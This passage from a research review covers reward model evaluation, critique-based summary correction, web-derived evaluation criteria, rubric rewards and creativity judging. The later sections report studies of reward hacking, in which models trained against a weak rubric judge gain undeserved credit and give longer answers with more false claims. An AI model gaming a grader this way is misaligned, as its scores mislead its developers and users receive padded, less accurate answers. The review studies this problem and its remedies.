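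No human annotator answered the new question in any of these experiments. In the most realistic one, GPT-4.1-mini compared preferences drawn from a set of 5,000, and random sampling again had the highest win rate, at 62.2% compared with 56.9% for score differences. Chittepu and colleagues call the question "cognitively natural", but an annotator would have to read up to two prompts and four responses to answer it. It is unknown whether people would answer it more consistently than they give ratings.

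### Reward model accuracy and the trained model

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used human judges to test whether that accuracy predicts the quality of a policy trained with the reward model. They used each of nine well-regarded reward models to label responses from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then trained a copy of the Llama model on each set of labels with DPO. They put the nine copies on Chatbot Arena, where visitors cast 12,190 votes.

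Four of the nine reward models did not improve the Llama model, including by far the largest, which has 340 billion parameters. A 7-billion-parameter reward model did much better than a 20-billion-parameter one from the same family.

The researchers compared these results with scores on their own benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations. Accuracy on individual pairs that people had labelled was the best predictor, correlating at 0.77 with the trained models' ratings. A reward model's score in its worst category predicted those ratings better than its average score did, perhaps because a policy in training can exploit any weak spot. Scores on RewardBench, the standard benchmark of the time, correlated negatively with the ratings.

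The 0.77 and the result from preference over preferences may both hold, because they measure accuracy on different data. The 80% accuracy in the latter was on held-out pairs from the training dataset, whereas Frick and colleagues tested reward models on votes about 20 other chatbots. Accuracy on unfamiliar responses may be the more useful measure. On RewardBench, which also uses outside data, random sampling beat iterative sampling by 78.9 to 76.7, though the negative correlation is a reason not to rely on that. The 0.77 is also uncertain, because with nine reward models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95, and Frick's team picked the best of many measures. They also used only one base model and only DPO.

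*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which Lambert also co-wrote, covered more reward models and a second training method. In most of the benchmark, a reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with results from best-of-16 sampling, which involves no further training.

With PPO, by contrast, a higher benchmark score did not reliably lead to a better policy. The team trained the same policy with each of 17 reward models and averaged its results on nine tests of knowledge, reasoning and other skills. Very poor reward models gave poor results, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark led to policies of similar quality. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the policy. These were built on Meta's own chat version of Llama, while the policy belonged to the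 Tülu family, which descends from the same Llama base model. Results also fell when the reward model had been trained on different prompts from those used in PPO.

This resembles the problem D2PO addresses, except that here the mismatch exists before training begins. Malik and colleagues conclude that high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good RLHF. They advise developers to copy the training recipe of the leaderboard's top reward model and apply it within their own setup, rather than download the model itself.

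## Written feedback and explicit evaluation criteria

A reward model's single score doesn't show what is wrong with a response. Durrett and his students tried two ways to provide this information. In one, a language model writes a critique of each error it finds. In the other, a system lists the criteria before anyone judges the response.

### Detect, critique, refine

*Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback* (Wadhwa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for correcting summaries that contain claims the source document doesn't support. The method, called "detect, critique, refine" (DCR), uses three models. A detector called MiniCheck compares each sentence of the summary with the document. For each sentence it flags, a critic identifies the wrong span, explains why it is wrong and suggests a fix. An editor then uses all the critiques to revise the summary with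 as few changes as possible. If the detector flags nothing, the summary is left unchanged.

One summary in the study claims that the Quds Force, a branch of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, "reports to the Supreme Leader of Iran". After the detector flags the sentence, the critic quotes the claim and explains that the document covers the leader's constitutional role but doesn't state this reporting line. It suggests writing instead that the leader has constitutional jurisdiction over the Revolutionary Guard, to which the Quds Force belongs. The editor inserts the new wording and leaves the rest almost unchanged. Shepherd, an earlier critique model that comments on whole responses, was much less useful here. It criticized the summary for not mentioning that the Quds Force is part of the Revolutionary Guard, although the summary's first sentence mentions this.

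The critic judges a summary's claims by whether the document supports them. In a summary about the Mars rover Curiosity, it flagged the claim that the rover would study the planet's geology and climate, which is true but not in the document.

DCR corrects finished responses without using the critique to train the model that wrote the summary. The team did not test DCR as a replacement for RLHF.

### How much the critiques helped

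The team fine-tuned a critic and an editor, both Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters, on critiques and edits written by GPT-4. They also ran the method with GPT-4 in both roles. They tested it on 267 short summaries of news broadcasts from TofuEval and 272 longer summaries from UltraChat. GPT-4 rated each summary's factual consistency from 1 to 5 before and after editing. The table gives the average change.

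| | Llama 3, TofuEval | Llama 3, UltraChat | GPT-4, TofuEval | GPT-4, UltraChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit directly | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Critique, then edit | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Detect, then edit | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Detect, critique, then edit | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.53 | 0.21 |

On TofuEval, the full method worked best for the Llama 3 models. The 0.04 for critique without detection mostly reflects a failure in training, so it is not strong evidence for the detector. That version of the critic had learned to answer "no error" almost every time, and it missed 99% of the errors that human annotators had described. The comparison between 0.19 and 0.33 is more informative because both methods use the detector and only one writes critiques. The summaries already averaged about 4.45 out of 5, so there was little room to improve.

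The content of the critique also mattered. With an editor that had not been fine-tuned, the gain on TofuEval was 0.19 when the critic gave only the location of the error, and 0.39 when it also gave the reason and a suggested fix.

GPT-4 needed the three steps much less. It did far better with DCR than when editing directly, but DCR was only slightly ahead of the two-step methods on TofuEval and behind both on UltraChat. When GPT-4 examined every sentence, its critiques matched 76% of the errors people had noted, but when it saw only the sentences the detector flagged, they matched 61%. The detector, MiniCheck, finds 64% of the unsupported sentences in TofuEval, and only 54% of the sentences it flags are unsupported.

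Those match rates don't count false alarms, however. Without the detector, GPT-4 changed 92% of the TofuEval summaries, although 57% of them were already correct. With the detector, it changed 49%. A developer who wants to leave good answers alone might accept the missed errors.

On UltraChat, DCR with Llama 3 gained no more on the factuality scale than direct editing did. It did raise AlignScore, a separate measure of agreement between a summary and its source, by 0.06, compared with 0.02 for direct editing. But when the Llama 3 editor changed an UltraChat summary, it deleted 42 words on average and added only 7, so some of that improvement may come from making fewer claims.

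GPT-4 wrote the training critiques, scored the edited summaries and judged whether a critique matched a human one, so its biases could have influenced all three. AlignScore also ranks DCR above direct editing for Llama 3 on TofuEval, which makes it less likely that the main result is an artefact of GPT-4's scoring.

A critique can also be wrong. In one case, Russia was closing the American consulate in Saint Petersburg, but the Llama 2 critic suggested writing that the US was closing the Russian consulate there. Editors tend to follow a critic's advice. In a manual check of 50 summaries, the Llama 3 editor carried out 96% of the critic's suggestions.

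Factual consistency suits this method because people mostly agree on what counts as an error, and a detector for these errors already exists. For a speech or a short story, someone first has to decide what a good response would contain.

### Finding criteria the prompt leaves out

Suppose a user asks for help drafting an academic talk on coffee intake and research productivity. A judge can easily check whether the response is a talk about coffee. A good talk also needs a compelling opening, clear research questions and a takeaway, but the user didn't mention any of these. In *EvalAgent*, Wadhwa, Sprague and colleagues (2025) call such unstated requirements implicit criteria and propose looking for them in expert advice published online.

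EvalAgent uses GPT-4o-mini for each step. It first turns the prompt into search queries such as "what are the key components of an academic talk", because searching for the prompt itself tends to return pages about coffee rather than academic talks. It then scores the pages for expertise and relevance, keeps the best five for each query and extracts their advice. Finally, it merges the advice, rewrites it as criteria specific to the prompt and ranks them by relevance. A judge can then score a response by the share of criteria it meets.

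The team tested the system on about 2,000 writing prompts from nine datasets. Human annotators reviewed a sample of the criteria, marking whether each was obvious from the prompt and rating its usefulness from 1 to 3. On three of the datasets, the team also measured recall, the share of human-written criteria that the generated list covers.

| Source of criteria | Average number | Rated obvious | Usefulness | Recall |
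|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting up the prompt | 6 | 96% | 2.94 | 0.28 |
| Prompting a model for 30 criteria | 30 | 78% | 2.67 | 0.62 |
| EvalAgent, web only | 22 | 58% | 2.46 | 0.50 |
| Human-written | 9 | 73% | 2.69 | – |

The web criteria were less obvious than the prompted ones, as intended, but annotators also found them less useful. Annotators may not have known enough about some tasks to see why a criterion mattered. One criterion for a story, for example, concerned moving from a specific moment to its broader implications. Another possible explanation is that the most important requirements of a task are usually the obvious ones. The human-written criteria scored closer to the prompted ones than to the web ones on both obviousness and usefulness, which fits the second explanation better.

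Web criteria seem to work best when added to prompted ones. Combining them with the 30 prompted criteria, for a total of about 55, gave a recall of 0.74, compared with 0.69 for 60 criteria that a model produced without searching. The gap was larger, 0.62 versus 0.54, on a small sample of 12 creative-writing prompts with criteria from experts.

The team also checked whether models could revise their responses to meet the criteria, a property they call actionability. GPT-4o's first responses met 57% of the web criteria and 65% of the prompted ones, and its revised responses met 90% and 92%. The gain was larger for the web criteria mainly because more of them were unmet at the start. GPT-4o fixed 77% of the unmet criteria in both cases.

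Wadhwa and colleagues divide judging open-ended work into two problems, choosing the criteria and getting a judge to apply them reliably. EvalAgent addresses only the first. The pass rates above depend on GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, and even excellent criteria are of little use if the judge credits a response for things it doesn't contain. The team suggested that criteria could also serve as training rewards but left this to future work.

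### Rubrics as training rewards

Other researchers soon trained models this way. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write a rubric of 7 to 20 items for each medical or scientific question. A judge checks the policy's response against each item, and the reward is the weighted share of items met:

reward = (total weight of items met) / (total weight of all items)

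If a rubric has an essential item worth 1.0, an important one worth 0.7 and an optional one worth 0.3, a response that meets only the first two earns 1.7 / 2.0, or 0.85. In a second version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single score from 1 to 10. This version did best overall, and on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, it scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than training on a judge's score without a rubric.

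Two of the findings bear on EvalAgent. Rubrics written for each prompt worked better than a fixed list of generic criteria, and they were better still when the model writing them could see a reference answer. In one experiment on HealthBench, rubrics written with a reference answer led to a score of 35.9%, compared with 32.0% for rubrics written without one and 34.8% for human-written rubrics. Information from outside the model helped, and EvalAgent searches the web to get such information. At least one later system, QuRL, combines the two ideas. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), it extracts rubrics for individual questions from web sources and trains on them.

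*Writer-R1* (2026) combines rubrics with written feedback. For each item in a writing rubric, the evaluator gives a score and comments on possible improvements. The scores become the reward, and a separate revision procedure uses the comments.

The HealthBench gain should be read with some caution, because GPT-4o-mini judged the responses in both training and the main evaluation. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) checked such a judge against a stronger panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as judge. At regular intervals, they counted how many of the model's newly credited rubric items all three panel members rejected.

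With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of undeserved credit on medical questions rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The judges' most common mistake was giving credit for an item with two requirements when the response met only one. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but the weaker one made about seven times as many.

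Besides these failures to apply the criteria, Mahmoud and colleagues found a failure in the criteria themselves, the other half of EvalAgent's division. They compared the medical model trained with the stronger judge to the model before training. The panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged without them. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

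The likely cause is that about 90% of the rubric weight rewarded a response for containing something, and only 9% rewarded it for being correct or leaving something out. For example, a rubric might have ten equally weighted items, nine naming facts to include and one forbidding false claims. A careful answer with five of the facts and no errors would score 0.6, while a longer one with eight of the facts and several errors would score 0.8. The trained responses did become much longer and contained more false claims, although this doesn't prove that the weighting was responsible. The problem resembles the length bias of learned reward models, except that here anyone can read the rubric and see what is missing.

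EvalAgent's criteria could have the same weakness if used for training. Advice on how to write a good talk mostly lists things to include, and a simple pass rate doesn't separately penalize padding or falsehood.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tracked the same problem during training. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as judge, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 regularly scored the model's answers on a separate benchmark. The score from Claude peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then fell, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the score from Claude fell 22 points from its peak.

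Their remedy is dropout, which ignores a random 30% to 50% of the rubric items at each step so that the same trick doesn't earn a reward every time. Late in training, the scores Claude gave on science questions were up to 7 points higher with dropout, but they still fell at least 16 points from their peak. The peaks were only about two points higher than without dropout, so stopping training at the right moment would achieve most of the benefit. Finding that moment requires a trustworthy second judge, and Claude cost about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini.

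Other proposals change the rubrics. *RubricArmor* (2026) fixes their defects before training, while *DR Tulu* (2025) updates them during training, much as D2PO updates its reward model. DR Tulu gives its judge one criterion at a time and instructs it to ignore the response's other qualities. This makes each question clearer, but none of the verdicts cover a fault that the criteria don't mention.

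### Asking the judge narrower questions

Durrett's group returned to the reliability of judges in *CREATE* (Wadhwa, Singha Roy and colleagues, 2026), a creativity benchmark with 931 questions. For each question, a model has to find many different ways of connecting two things, such as an actor and someone born in a particular town. Each answer is a path of links, for example from the actor to a co-star to the co-star's birthplace.

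The judge is never asked how creative an answer is. It decides whether each link is true and estimates how many people or things could stand in the same relation. An actor has far more co-stars than stepfathers, so a link through a stepfather is more specific. A relation with ten or fewer possible members scores 5, and one with 5,000 or more scores 1. A path's quality q is the score of its weakest link, or zero if any link is false. A separate program measures d, the path's distance from the most similar path already counted. The total is:

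creative utility = Σ γ^(i−1) · q_i · d_i

Here i is the path's position in the list, and γ sets how quickly later paths lose value. With γ at 0.9, a first path of quality 4 adds 4 points, since its distance counts as 1. A second path with the same quality but a distance of 0.5 adds 0.9 × 4 × 0.5, or 1.8.

Wadhwa and colleagues compared this with asking a judge to rate overall creativity from 1 to 5. Agreement among three judge models was 0.76 for the metric and 0.31 for the overall rating, where 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5 ranked first of six models under every judge with the metric, but third, fourth or fifth with the overall rating. They conclude that scoring the whole answer with a judge is "not a viable basis" for the benchmark.

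Part of that stability is built in, because the distances between paths don't depend on the judge. Judges can also agree with each other and be wrong. The metric had a moderate correlation of 0.55 with creativity ratings by two of the researchers, though the two didn't fully agree with each other either. Judges can make mistakes even on narrow questions. Only about half of the links that the judge labeled false were actually false, and many of its mistakes involved obscure people or things, so the benchmark may undervalue some of the unusual connections it is meant to reward.

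Like the group's earlier work, CREATE divides a judgment into parts. EvalAgent searches for more criteria for ordinary writing tasks, whereas CREATE uses an artificial task that can be judged with a few factual questions. Nobody in the study trained a model to maximize the metric, so it is unknown whether narrow questions would be more reliable than rubrics when a model is trained against them.

The instability of overall ratings also matters for the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, which used judges without rubrics to show that the trained model had got worse. Their evidence is stronger than a single overall score because the judges compared two responses directly and all three agreed on the direction of the changes. But the judges were language models, and no humans compared the two models' answers.
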